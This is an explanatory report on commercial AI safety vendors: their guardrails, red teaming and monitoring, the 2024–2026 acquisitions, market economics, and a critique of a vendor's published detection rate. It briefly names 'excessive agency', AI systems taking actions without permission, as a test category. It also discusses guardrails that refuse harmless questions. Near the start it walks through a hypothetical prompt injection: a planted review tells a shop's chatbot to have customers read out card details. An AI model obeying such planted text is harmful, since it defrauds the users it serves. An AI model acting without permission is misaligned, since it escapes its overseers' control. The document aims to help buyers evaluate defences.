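# Commercial trust and safety vendors and their influence on AI safety practice

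## What AI safety vendors sell and who buys it

Deployers are companies that put AI systems in front of users, whether or not they built the underlying models. They often buy some of their safety tools and services from other companies, usually called vendors. Vendors sell filters that block harmful text, testing that involves attacking a system to find weaknesses, and monitoring for abuse.

The business grew out of two older ones. Trust and safety is the internet platforms' name for preventing abuse of an online service, for example by taking down terrorist videos or banning fraudsters. Cybersecurity protects computer systems from intruders. A chatbot needs both, since a user can ask it for something harmful and an outsider can trick it into working against its owner. Firms from both trades now compete for the same customers.

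Besides whether the products work as advertised, this market raises two questions that get less attention. One is whether vendors influence what counts as a safe deployment, since they write the tests and filters. The other is whether companies that buy safety products become less able to do safety work themselves. Much depends on what the vendor can see, what it returns to the customer, and who decides what to block.

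### One message through a chatbot

A hypothetical online shop has a chatbot that answers questions about products. The shop rents the chatbot's language model from a developer and adds its own instructions. When a customer asks whether a certain kettle is any good, the chatbot fetches the kettle's reviews to summarise them. A fraudster has planted a review containing a sentence that instructs the model to tell customers to ring a certain number and read out their card details.

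The fraudster's trick is a prompt injection, which uses instructions hidden in material that a model reads to try to take over its behaviour. In a jailbreak, the user writes a prompt to make the model ignore its safety rules, for instance by asking it to play a character who has none. Vendors use these terms more loosely. The *AI Security Reference*, a product guide from the vendor Alice, also counts an override typed by the user as "direct" prompt injection, which overlaps with jailbreaking. Two vendors' figures for prompt injection therefore may not cover the same attacks.

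The shop can first catch the planted review through red teaming, weeks before the customer turns up. In red teaming, a vendor attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses. The vendor needs access to a test copy and a statement of what the shop wants to forbid. Its staff or software then send hostile messages, plant hostile documents and record what the chatbot does. Alice sells this service as WonderBuild, which tests for prompt injection, jailbreaks, leaks of personal data and breaches of the customer's own policies, in text, images, audio and video. The shop gets back a list of the attacks that worked. Red teaming doesn't block those attacks, so the shop then decides whether to rewrite the chatbot's instructions, stop it from reading reviews, put off the launch, or go ahead anyway.

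A guardrail is software outside the model that checks inputs, outputs or actions while the customer waits, and blocks those that break a policy. It is often itself a smaller model trained to classify text. It checks the customer's question before the chatbot's model receives it, and the answer before she sees it. Her question is harmless, so a guardrail that checked only what users type would miss the attack in the review. Lakera, a Zurich start-up, sells one that also checks the documents a chatbot fetches and the data it receives from connected tools, according to Check Point, the security company that bought Lakera. That guardrail could catch the fraud either in the review or in the answer containing the telephone number.

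A guardrail typically returns a verdict or a score for each category of harm. It has to respond quickly, and Alice advertises a response time of less than 150 milliseconds for its guardrail, WonderFence. The shop's settings then determine whether the chatbot refuses, gives a stock reply, passes the conversation to a human, or carries on while the system logs the event. The shop formally decides what to block, but the vendor has already chosen the categories, the examples used to train the software to recognize them, and the default score that counts as harmful, which a shop with no safety staff may never change.

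A vendor that runs a guardrail on its own servers receives the text of every conversation the guardrail checks. A customer that runs the software on its own machines can keep the text there, but the vendor then learns from new attacks only if the customer reports them.

Abuse monitoring means watching accounts and conversations over time for signs of misuse. Forty reviews with the same telephone number, from accounts all opened on one afternoon, are much stronger evidence of misuse than one odd review. An outside vendor doing this work needs account identifiers and times as well as text, and perhaps log-in or payment records. The vendor returns cases to investigate, and the deployer suspends the accounts, warns customers or goes to the police. Deployers have good reasons not to hand over such records, and some of the available products are software for their own staff. The *Functional Mapping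 of the Safety Tooling Landscape*, an online catalogue of trust and safety tools, includes one such program, Osprey, which combines a rules engine with a screen for investigators.

Alice describes WonderCheck, the third product in its AI range, as monitoring, but it repeats the red-team attacks on a schedule after launch to find out whether an update has changed the system's behaviour. This is useful, but it does not examine who is using the chatbot. A buyer of WonderBuild, WonderFence and WonderCheck would have two kinds of testing and a filter, and would still need somebody to review accounts. Alice also advertises testing in more than 120 languages but blocking in more than 20, so it may find a weakness in a language for which it does not advertise a guardrail.

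### Detection and false alarms

Two rates measure how well a guardrail separates harmful messages from harmless ones, and neither is very useful without the other. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of harmful messages it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages it flags.

Suppose the shop's chatbot receives 10,000 messages in a week and 100 of them are harmful. A guardrail that flags 90 of those 100 has a detection rate of 90%. If it also flags 198 of the 9,900 harmless messages, its false-positive rate is 2%. Even with these rates, 198 of the 288 flagged messages, or 69%, are harmless. That share rises as harmful messages become rarer. If only 10 of the 10,000 messages were harmful, the same two rates would produce 9 correct flags and about 200 false ones.

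Lowering the score at which a guardrail flags a message catches more harmful messages, but it also flags more harmless ones, which annoys customers. A program that flagged every message would have a perfect detection rate. Buyers therefore learn very little from a detection rate unless the vendor also publishes the false-positive rate at the same setting.

The shop also learns about the two kinds of error differently. Some customers will complain when the chatbot refuses their harmless questions. In the first version of the example, 10 of the 9,712 unflagged messages are harmful, so an employee would find about one for every 970 messages read. Unless the shop pays for that reading or tests the guardrail on a separate set of messages it already knows to be harmful, it has to take the detection rate on trust.

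### Where the sellers came from

Alice was founded in 2018 as ActiveFence, a content moderation firm that helped large platforms decide which user posts to remove, limit or leave up. Its researchers investigated extremist forums, scams and manipulation campaigns. The company changed its name in January 2026. *Why We Became Alice* (Bar, 2026) attributes the change to generative AI, which had learned from the same internet whose worst content ActiveFence had spent years cataloguing, and which now let anyone produce such material in seconds without skill. The company kept the catalogue, which it calls Rabbit Hole and says contains billions of examples, and built its AI products on it.

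It is uncertain how far the old expertise carries over. Somebody who knows how a terrorist group's recruiters phrase things can help a chatbot's owner recognise them. It is less clear that the same knowledge helps against the planted kettle review, where the text may look innocent and the danger lies in what the model does with it.

Other moderation firms have a similar history. The most prominent start-ups were founded between 2017 and 2021 and come from France, Israel, the UK and the US, with former employees of large platforms in senior posts, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Evolving Trust and Safety Vendor Ecosystem*. They make their money from subscriptions. After the technology industry's downturn, platforms had less money for building their own moderation tools and less interest in doing so, and a subscription that promised compliance with new European rules became an alternative.

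AI security start-ups such as Lakera and CalypsoAI came to chatbots from cybersecurity. CalypsoAI, founded in 2018, sold testing and runtime protection to customers such as the data company Palantir. Its lead investor, Paladin Capital Group, reported that it had raised more than $40 million by the time it found a buyer. These firms charge companies to use their software, but many relied on investors' money while the market was young.

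The large security companies that have been buying AI safety vendors sell products in bundles, and a guardrail is another product they can include. Security subscriptions brought in $1,219 million of Check Point's $2,725 million in revenue in 2025 (Check Point, 2026). Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, do something similar with their own tools. Amazon sells an image moderation service, Rekognition, and Microsoft has a moderation platform, Community Sift. Such cloud services usually charge by use, on the same bill as the computing.

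Model developers mostly give their guardrails away. The *Functional Mapping of the Safety Tooling Landscape* includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, Meta's Llama Guard and Google DeepMind's ShieldGemma. The developers presumably benefit because guardrails make their models easier for other companies to deploy. Unlike most guardrails, OpenAI's tool classifies text according to a policy that the deployer writes, so the deployer chooses the categories instead of the seller. The deployer therefore needs someone who can write such a policy.

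Some vendors sell human moderation. Tech Policy Press' *Online Safety Depends on a Growing Trust and Safety Vendor Ecosystem* describes how the largest platforms moved this work from their own staff to outsourcing firms as the volume of user posts grew. Accenture and Teleperformance are well-known examples, and such firms commonly bill for hours worked or items reviewed. Besedo combines software with human moderators. The software handles the obvious cases, and multilingual moderators decide the rest, which helps retrain the software.

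Other organisations give tools away too, sometimes with support from model developers. Guardrails AI offers a free Python framework for checking the inputs and outputs of an AI application. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), which launched in February 2025 with support from Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox, provides the Osprey program mentioned above. Its backers, rather than its users, pay for it. Deployers can download all these tools for free, but they still pay for the computers to run them and for someone to set them up.

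The groups overlap. Amazon, Google and Meta all offer their own safety tools, and Alice lists all three as customers.

### The acquisitions of 2024 to 2026

In *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, the research firm Forrester counted eight purchases of AI security start-ups by large security companies in 18 months, for more than $2.0 billion in all. Several of the commonly cited prices are uncertain. Cisco disclosed no financial terms when it announced its purchase of Robust Intelligence, according to SecurityWeek's *Cisco to Acquire AI Security Firm Robust Intelligence*, and the usual figure of $500 million is an estimate. The deal closed in September 2024, according to an update to Cisco's *Fortifying the Future of Security for AI* (2024). CrowdStrike (2025) also left out the price when it announced that it would buy Pangea. The $260 million figure comes from the *Wall Street Journal*,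 as cited in CRN's *CrowdStrike To Expand AI Security Portfolio With Deal To Acquire Pangea* (2025).

Forrester estimated that Check Point paid about $300 million for Lakera, while Check Point reported about $190 million in net cash. Net cash normally excludes money already in the acquired company's accounts and any payment in shares, which may explain part of the gap. Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, gave no price for Chatterbox Labs, a London testing and guardrail firm founded in 2011. Red Hat plans to release the firm's technology as open source over time.

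| Start-up | Buyer | Date | Price | Where the price comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | Completion announced 24 September 2024 | About $500 million (estimate) | Forrester |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | Completed 22 July 2025 | $634.5 million | Annual report of Palo Alto Networks |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | Announced about September 2025 | $180 million | Paladin Capital Group, lead investor |
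| Pangea | CrowdStrike | Announced 16 September 2025 | About $260 million (press report) | CRN |
| Lakera | Check Point | Completed in the fourth quarter of 2025 | About $190 million, net cash | Check Point |
| Chatterbox Labs | Red Hat | Announced 16 December 2025 | No public figure | Red Hat |

These sums do not prove that the products work. Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI for $634.5 million but valued its technology at only $70 million in its accounts. It recorded $515.8 million as goodwill, the part of a price that a buyer cannot assign to any identifiable asset, and attributed this mainly to the workforce and the expected benefits of combining the two companies' products. On top of the price, it set aside about $79 million in share awards for future work by Protect AI's staff. Forrester similarly says that the buyers wanted scarce experts and a quick route to market, and above all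 did not want to be the only large security company with nothing to offer on AI.

Customers increasingly get AI protection as a feature of products they already have, such as firewalls. This saves effort, but it also means that a company can acquire a guardrail by renewing a contract, without ever having compared it with another. Model developers are now buying vendors too. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would acquire the testing firm Promptfoo (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

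### How big the sector is

The UK government's *UK Safety Tech Sector* (2026) counted 145 safety tech firms in the country, with about 3,900 staff and estimated revenue of £704 million in 2024. Revenue was up 13% on the year before and had more than tripled since 2019. Much of this work is unrelated to chatbots, because the count includes age checks, web filters for schools and digital forensics for the police. It also excludes the big technology companies' own safety tools. The £704 million could therefore overstate or understate spending on AI safety.

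The number of UK firms that sell security for AI systems rose from 66 to 111 between two successive studies by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to the later one, *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026). Some of the rise may come from better counting, since the earlier study, *AI and software cyber security market analysis*, used a method it described as experimental, which relied partly on machine sorting of websites.

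Investors prefer security firms to online safety firms. The UK's online safety firms raised a total of £24 million in 2024, down from £42 million in 2023. Check Point paid several times the 2024 total for Lakera, a security firm.

### Who buys, and what they can check

Alice's customer list contains three kinds of company. Anthropic and Cohere develop AI models, while TikTok and the games company Riot Games run online platforms. Deliveroo is an example of the third kind, companies that use AI to support another business, in its case meal delivery. Alice does not say what each customer buys.

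Model developers are the buyers best able to judge what vendors sell them. They employ people who attack models, so they can rerun any successful attack a vendor reports to check it. They can also hire two vendors to test the same model and compare the results. But they often buy knowledge that would take them a long time to build up, such as how a particular extremist movement talks in a language few of their staff read. In such areas, even a developer may struggle to tell whether a vendor searched thoroughly.

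A large platform has a different advantage in its years of moderation decisions, user reports and appeals, which it can use to test a guardrail before paying for it. A small platform has fewer such records and perhaps nobody with time to run the test. Tech Policy Press' *Trust & Safety for Investors* notes that the biggest platforms control much of the sector's spending and tend to keep more of the work in-house, which is a risk for vendors. The UK government's *Technology and Trust and Safety Report* describes trust and safety teams that invest in both in-house and purchased technology.

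Ordinary companies make up more of the market than discussion of AI laboratories and social networks suggests. The UK government collected the customers and partners that safety firms name on their websites. Firms that offer moderation and similar services to platforms and brands named 30 in retail, 29 in technology and 27 in banking and finance. Vendors choose which customers to display, so these counts are better evidence of the range of buyers than of each industry's share.

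These companies also have the fewest resources for checking what they buy. Around half of the security providers that DSIT surveyed said that interest is low where clients think their existing measures are enough or underestimate the risk of a breach, which the providers attributed partly to clients' limited understanding of the threats. The providers are not neutral, since they sell the services these clients aren't buying, but the invented shop fits their description. It has no collection of harmful messages to test a guardrail with and no employee assigned to read the messages that the guardrail doesn't flag. It will hear about harmless questions that the chatbot refuses to answer, but it won't hear about the kettle review until a customer's card has been emptied.

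## Economic theory: buying safety that the buyer cannot check

A shop that cannot tell whether its guardrail works faces a problem economists have studied since 1970, mostly by looking at used cars, insurance and inspections. Some of their theories explain how such a market can fill up with bad products, while others explain why a specialist seller may still do the job better than the buyer's own staff.

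### The market for lemons

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) asked what happens when used-car sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons" in American slang) and buyers do not. His argument also applies to guardrails, as illustrated here with invented numbers.

Suppose half the guardrails on sale are good and half are weak. A good one is worth 100 to a buyer and costs the vendor 80 to supply, because the vendor employs people to study new attacks. A weak one is worth 20 and costs 10. If buyers could tell them apart, both kinds would sell, the good ones for between 80 and 100 and the weak ones for between 10 and 20.

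Buyers who can't tell good guardrails from weak ones will pay the same for either. If good guardrails are worth 100 to a buyer, weak ones are worth 20, and half of those on sale are good, a buyer who picks at random gets 60 on average and won't pay more than that. A vendor whose good guardrails cost 80 to supply loses 20 on every sale at that price and leaves the market. Buyers then realise that only weak guardrails remain, and the price falls to 20.

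With fifty guardrails of each kind, the full market would have created 1,500 of value, 20 for each good guardrail and 10 for each weak one. The surviving market sells only the weak ones and creates 500. Its buyers are not cheated, since they pay 20 for a guardrail worth 20. The other 1,000 is lost because nobody sells the good guardrails, even though buyers want them and vendors could supply them at a profit. Akerlof counted this kind of lost trade among the costs of dishonesty, in addition to what cheated buyers lose.

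If a share *g* of the guardrails is good, a buyer will pay up to 20 + 80*g*, which reaches 80 when *g* is three quarters. Above that share, the good vendors can stay in the market. In Akerlof's own example, no cars are sold at all, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. The cars' values to their owners are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and each car is worth one and a half times as much to a buyer. At a price of 1, only owners who value their cars at 1 or less will sell, so the average car on offer is worth 0.5 to its owner and 0.75 to a buyer, who refuses to pay 1. A lower price drives out the best of the remaining cars, and the same problem recurs at every price.

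Among buyers of AI safety products, this theory fits the online shop much better than a large model developer, which can test a guardrail on its own data. Akerlof's car owner learns what he has bought by driving it. The shop hears mostly about false alarms, so a vendor hoping to renew a subscription has a reason to reduce them, even if that lets more attacks through.

Other assumptions fit less well. Guardrails don't all sell at one price, and some are free. Their quality can also change after the sale, as attackers find new methods. Above all, the model predicts a shrinking market, but the number of AI security firms in the UK has been growing. The model can explain this growth if buyers are too optimistic. Buyers who believe that nine guardrails in ten are good will pay up to 92, whatever the true share. At that price a vendor makes 82 on each weak guardrail, so the market could grow quickly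 even if most guardrails were weak.

Even a buyer with perfect information might buy too little safety, because some of the benefit goes to other people. The example assumes that the shop receives all 100 of the benefit, but when the planted kettle review works, the shop's customer loses money. If 40 of the 100 goes to customers and only 60 to the shop, even a perfectly informed shop won't pay 80. In *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), Anderson and Moore argue that systems are particularly prone to fail when the person guarding them is not the person who suffers from the failure. In their example of card fraud, American banks generally had to refund a disputed transaction unless they could show that the customer was cheating, while British banks could generally avoid paying by insisting that their cash machines were secure. The British banks spent more on security and still suffered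 more fraud. Anderson and Moore suggest that staff at the British banks became careless because they knew customers' complaints would not be taken seriously.

### When the seller does not know either

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, described the software market as a market for lemons in a 2001 paper. Anderson and Moore write that buyers have no reason to trust vendors' claims about security, so they have no reason to pay more for it, and vendors have little reason to invest in it. Customers reward new features and early release, both of which compete with careful testing. But Anderson and Moore concede that in many cases even the vendor doesn't know how secure its software is, unlike Akerlof's sellers, who always know what they are selling.

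*The Market for Silver Bullets* (Grigg, 2008) builds a rival theory on this gap. In Grigg's example, the owner of a burglar alarm can check that it switches on and beeps, but not that it prevents burglaries. Hiring a burglar to try the house helps only a little, because one burglar won't find every weak point and may not resemble the next one. The alarm's maker knows no more about future burglars than the owner does. Grigg concludes that neither side in a security market has enough information to trade rationally, and he calls the products of such a market silver bullets.

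In Akerlof's theory, good sellers know that the price is too low for them, and they leave the market. In Grigg's, nobody knows which sellers ought to leave, and buyers look for protection from blame. After a breach, competitors point to whatever the victim failed to buy, and the bad publicity can do more harm than the breach itself. A company that has bought the same products as everyone else is much harder to single out. The industry therefore settles on a set of "best practices", partly by chance, and companies follow them because departing from them is risky. In such a market, the shop might buy a guardrail mainly so that it can say it has one.

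Grigg admits that his evidence on what sellers know is anecdotal. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) discusses research that Microsoft and the security company RSA commissioned from Forrester. Nearly every company in the research rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. This supports Anderson and Grigg's shared view that buyers don't know what they are getting, but it doesn't show how much sellers know.

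Whether a guardrail vendor knows more than the buyer about how well its product works probably depends on the attack. The vendor can measure its detection rate on thousands of known jailbreaks and most buyers can't, which is close to Akerlof's case. Nobody can measure the detection rate for a method that hasn't been invented yet, so the vendor is also guessing about future attacks.

### When the inspected party pays the inspector

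One remedy is to have an expert inspect the product, but the party with the most to gain from a good result often hires the expert. A guardrail vendor may commission a laboratory to test its product, or a deployer may pay a red team and show the report to its customers. The inspector wants to be hired again, and a harsh report makes that less likely.

The conflict is weaker when the report stays inside the company, because a deployer that wants to fix its chatbot before launch has good reason to want to know its faults. The conflict becomes serious when the deployer wants to use the report to persuade someone else.

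Credit ratings are the best-known example. Companies that issue bonds often pay the agencies that rate them, and investors rely on the ratings. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake (cited in Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

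Certificates can also mislead, because the companies that most need to look trustworthy have the strongest reason to buy them. Anderson and Moore report a study by Edelman, who found that about 3% of websites were malicious, compared with 8% of those certified by one large vendor.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In studies of ratings and certificates, it is hard to separate the effect of payment from everything else that differs among clients and inspectors, because they choose each other. Duflo and colleagues changed this arrangement at random in the Indian state of Gujarat.

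Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. The plants chose and paid their own auditors, who visited three times a year and reported to the state's pollution control board. As safeguards, auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. The system still worked badly. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

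The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, unannounced.
- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy, so that the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

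Towards the end, the engineers also repeated readings at plants under the old system. They found about 56% of those readings within the legal limits, whereas the auditors had reported about 85%, so the auditors had falsely reported about 29% of the readings as compliant. For particulates, a form of air pollution, the auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the engineers found 59%. Many of the false figures were just under the limit, where they would presumably attract little attention.

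The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. This is strong evidence that the incentives caused the drop in false reports, rather than the new system attracting more honest firms.

Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the four economists' research network, gives this as a 28% cut in emissions. This result is less secure than the one on false reports. Water pollution accounted for most of the fall, and the drop in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also affect the estimate. When the researchers capped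 the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14, though they give reasons to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts and many of them remained over the limit.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most. Reported pollution jumped at the treated plants when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. For instance, if plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some repeat checks. The pollution board approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks in 2012 and put them into practice in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research.

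Red teaming would be harder to reform this way. A second engineer can repeat a pollution reading a few days later and expect a similar number. Repeating the attacks in a red team's report wouldn't reveal the ones that team missed. A second team could run its own search, but two competent teams may well find different weaknesses, so a gap between their reports wouldn't prove that either had been lazy. Gujarat's regulator could also punish polluters, and in the year before the study it had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of the plants. An honest report about a chatbot will change less if nobody can act on it.

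### Contracts that leave quality out

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) asks when a government should hire a contractor rather than use its own employees. The answer depends on what a contract can specify. A prison contract can require a certain number of meals, but specifying exactly when a guard may use force is much harder.

In their model, whoever runs the service can put effort into two things that the contract leaves open. Effort *e* on cutting costs saves *c(e)* but reduces quality by *b(e)*. Effort *i* on improvements adds *β(i)* to quality, after the cost of making them. The best outcome for everyone together maximises

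*c(e) − b(e) − e + β(i) − i*.

A contractor keeps the whole saving from a cost cut. To get paid for an improvement, it has to bargain with the government, and it receives half the value. It therefore maximises

*c(e) − e + ½β(i) − i*.

The contractor ignores the damage to quality, *b(e)*, and so cuts costs too much. Employees need permission to make either kind of change, so they take the damage into account. But they receive only a share λ/2 of any net gain, so they do too little of both. Here λ lies between 0 and 1, and is lower when the employer could easily replace them and keep using their ideas.

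An invented example shows both effects. A vendor could dismiss the analysts who follow Portuguese-language fraud. This would save 30, reduce the guardrail's value to the customer by 25 and require 10 of effort, for an overall loss of 5. The vendor would still make the cut because it gains 20 after effort. An employee with λ of one half would not, because a quarter of the net saving of 5 is less than the effort required. An improvement worth 40 might require 15 of effort. The vendor would receive 20 and make it, while the employee would receive only 10 and would not. The customer therefore gets both the harmful cut and the useful improvement if it outsources, and neither if it keeps the work in-house.

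Which effect matters more depends on the service. Hart and colleagues favour contractors for rubbish collection, where cheaper staff do little harm, and for weapons, where a buyer can specify performance and innovation is very valuable. They are more doubtful about prisons. Over fifteen months, one private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, compared with 21 and 51 at two state prisons, though differences in reporting may explain part of the gap. The contract for a detention centre in New Jersey specified what sort of workers the contractor should hire, but still allowed it to employ guards whose previous job was guarding warehouses.

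AI safety products have something in common with both weapons and prisons. A contract can specify a guardrail's response time, the number of languages it covers, and even its detection rate on an agreed set of examples, but it can't easily specify how hard the vendor must look for attacks outside that set. The government in the model can at least see quality fall, even if it can't prove it in court. The shop can't see this, so it also gets less help from competition, which works well when customers can judge quality and vendors lose money by cutting it.

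### Knowing enough to buy

Some buyers could learn to judge what they are buying. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) argues that a company's ability to recognise and use outside knowledge depends largely on what it already knows. The paper draws on research about how individuals learn, including a study in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another, LISP, much more effectively than students who started with LISP. Similarly, a company's own research produces results and also helps it understand other people's results.

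A company can buy only part of this understanding. New recruits and consultants may know the technology, but they need time to learn the company's products and routines. A single in-house expert may not be enough either, because colleagues need some background to use what the expert tells them. A red-team report on the shop's chatbot is much more useful if someone at the shop knows why the chatbot reads reviews and what would break if it stopped.

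Cohen and Levinthal also describe what they call lockout. A company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may miss important developments there and so see no reason to start again, while catching up becomes more expensive. Similarly, a deployer that handed all its safety work to a vendor could become unable to tell that the vendor had fallen behind, and so see no need to rebuild its own team.

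Their theory concerns innovation, and they tested it on research spending, so applying it to safety services is an analogy. It also gives no reason to avoid vendors altogether. A company falls into the trap by giving up its own work, and it can buy red teaming while keeping people who study the results. The theory implies that a company's own research doesn't improve its ability to use outside knowledge when that knowledge is easy to use without special expertise. A simple spam filter may be an example. Finding out whether companies that buy safety services do let their own teams decline would require looking at the record of those teams.

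### The case for specialised sellers

A small company can rarely afford a good in-house safety team. Suppose keeping up with new jailbreaks takes a group of researchers costing £600,000 a year. The online shop couldn't afford them, but a vendor with 300 customers can spread the cost at £2,000 each. Specialists also get more practice. Someone who attacks chatbots every week will probably find weaknesses that an employee who tries it once a year would miss.

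Anderson and Moore give another reason to pool this work. A program's correctness can depend on its most careless programmer, but finding its flaws may depend on the sum of everyone's efforts. They conclude that software companies should hire more testers and fewer, better programmers. By the same reasoning, an outside red team is useful even to a developer with a strong team of its own, as long as it adds to that team's work rather than replacing it.

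A vendor can also combine information about attacks on many customers. Grigg explains why companies rarely share such information. A company that reports an attack bears the cost and embarrassment, while its competitors get much of the benefit. A vendor that runs its guardrail on its own servers sees the attacks anyway. If a fraudster tries the kettle trick on one shop, the vendor can protect the others the same day. This may be the strongest argument for vendors, since no in-house team can do the same. But when hundreds of companies rely on the same guardrail, an attacker who gets past it once can get past it at all of them.

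In-house teams have conflicts of interest too. An employee who tests a chatbot may report to the manager who wants to launch it. An outside tester with many clients has less to lose by annoying one of them.

Sellers also have ways to prove their quality. Akerlof pointed out that a brand name lets customers retaliate for a disappointing product by no longer buying the brand. Only some customers need to find out about failures for this to work. If a vendor sells the same guardrail to a large platform and a small shop, the platform's tests protect the shop as well.

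A warranty moves the risk from buyer to seller. A vendor that promised compensation for missed attacks would have a reason to catch them, and sellers of weak products could not afford to make the same promise if the payouts were large enough. Grigg found that security vendors tended instead to disclaim responsibility in their contracts. Vendors have some excuse, because whether an attack succeeds also depends on how the customer sets up the product.

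Insurers could judge safety measures on buyers' behalf, which is one of the ideas behind insurance-backed standards for AI. Anderson and Moore describe how an insurer sets a premium after looking at a company's systems, may advise on improvements, and collects data over time on which measures prevent losses. In 2006 they found the market for such insurance underdeveloped, partly because one attack can hit many policyholders at once. That problem would be worse if many companies used the same guardrail.

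### Where the predictions differ

What vendors publish is a good place to look for evidence. If a test that buyers trust costs 5 in the first example, a vendor of good guardrails can take it, show the result and charge up to 100, which more than covers its costs of 85. Buyers will then assume that a vendor with no result to show has a weak product. With many grades of quality, the second-best vendors would publish too, so that buyers didn't confuse them with the worst, and so on through the lower grades. Economists call this the full disclosure principle, and a lecturer at MIT taught it as roughly the inverse of Akerlof's result. It requires that buyers trust the test and notice when a vendor hasn't taken it.

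| Question | If the critics of outsourcing are right | If the defenders of vendors are right |
|---|---|---|
| Do paid guardrails beat free ones? | Price has little to do with detection | Paid ones do better, especially against new attacks |
| What do vendors publish? | Detection rates on tests of their own choosing | Detection and false-positive rates, with access for outside testers |
| Does it matter who pays for a test? | Findings are milder when the inspected party pays | Findings are similar, because testers protect their reputations |
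| Where is quality worst? | In whatever contracts leave out, such as new kinds of attack | Nowhere consistently worse than in-house work |
| What happens to buyers' own teams? | They shrink and become worse at judging vendors | They hand over routine work and keep the judgement |
| What happens after a failure? | Customers stay, because they don't find out or because competitors use the same product | Customers leave, or the vendor compensates them |

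Both sides could be right about different buyers if vendors serve large platforms well and small shops badly. Sales figures can't resolve the disagreement, because demand would grow if the products worked, if buyers were too optimistic, or if each company bought a guardrail because its competitors had one.

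## Vendors' own claims and the tests they take part in

If buyers can't judge guardrails for themselves, a vendor with a good one should want to publish test results. F5, a maker of equipment and software that direct and protect internet traffic, bought CalypsoAI and has published two sets of results. In March 2026 its marketing chief announced that F5's guardrail, AI Guardrails, had blocked 19,356 of 19,679 attacks (98.36%) in a test by SecureIQLab, a laboratory in Austin, Texas.

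There is no particular reason to doubt the count, but how useful it is to a buyer depends on who chose the attacks, whether the test included harmless messages, which version and settings the lab used, who paid for the test, and who could have stopped the result from being published.

### What the 98.36% measured

SecureIQLab chose the attacks, and F5 says it had no part in designing or running the test. This is an advantage over a vendor's own test. Even an honest vendor would tend to overstate its product's performance, because it would probably draw the attacks from the collection it used to train the guardrail.

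The attacks fell into ten categories. F5 (2026) gives scores for five of them, from 98.68% for "excessive agency", which covers AI systems taking actions without permission, to 99.72% for toxic output. F5 gives a lower score, 95.7% for unsafe outputs, on the download page for the full report. In that category about one attack in 23 got through, compared with one in 350 for toxic output. Neither page gives scores for the other four.

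F5 also promotes the test's size, advertising "20K+" test cases on its download page (the actual number is 19,679) and saying that the number ensures statistical confidence. The usual formula gives a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points for a sample this large, but it assumes that each attack is a separate draw from the attacks customers will face. Test sets often contain many variations on the same trick. In another SecureIQLab test of F5's products, roughly 40 test cases produced about 2,000 messages, or 50 each. If the lab built the larger test in the same way, its 19,679 attacks came from about 400 ideas. A guardrail that catches one version of a trick will often catch most of the others, so the margin could be up to seven times wider, or a little over one percentage point, and that still doesn't account for tricks the lab didn't think of.

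AI Guardrails scored 99.33% on prompt injection. F5's download page calls this direct prompt injection, in which attackers write inputs to override a system's instructions. In the example of the online shop and the kettle, the chatbot itself fetches the fraudster's planted review, so the score doesn't show how often AI Guardrails would catch that attack. F5 nonetheless writes that the product keeps a system within its limits "regardless of how sophisticated the attack", which is hard to reconcile with any misses.

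A more serious omission concerns harmless messages. F5 describes all 19,679 items as attacks, and neither page gives a false-positive rate for the test.

The missing false positive rate makes a large practical difference. A guardrail with F5's detection rate would catch 98 of the 100 harmful messages among the shop's weekly 10,000. If it wrongly flagged 0.5% of the harmless messages, it would raise about 50 false alarms, and two thirds of its flags would be correct. F5's page on the other test lists a "false positive avoidance" of 93.4% for its web firewall, an older kind of product that blocks malicious web traffic. This suggests that the firewall blocked 6.6% of harmless traffic. At that rate, the shop would get about 650 false alarms a week, and only 13% of the flags would be correct. AI Guardrails works differently and may do much better than the firewall, but a buyer can't tell from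 the 98.36% detection rate.

F5's pages also don't state which version of AI Guardrails the lab tested or which settings it used. The lab may have used the settings F5 recommends to everyone, or stricter ones that would irritate a real shop's customers.

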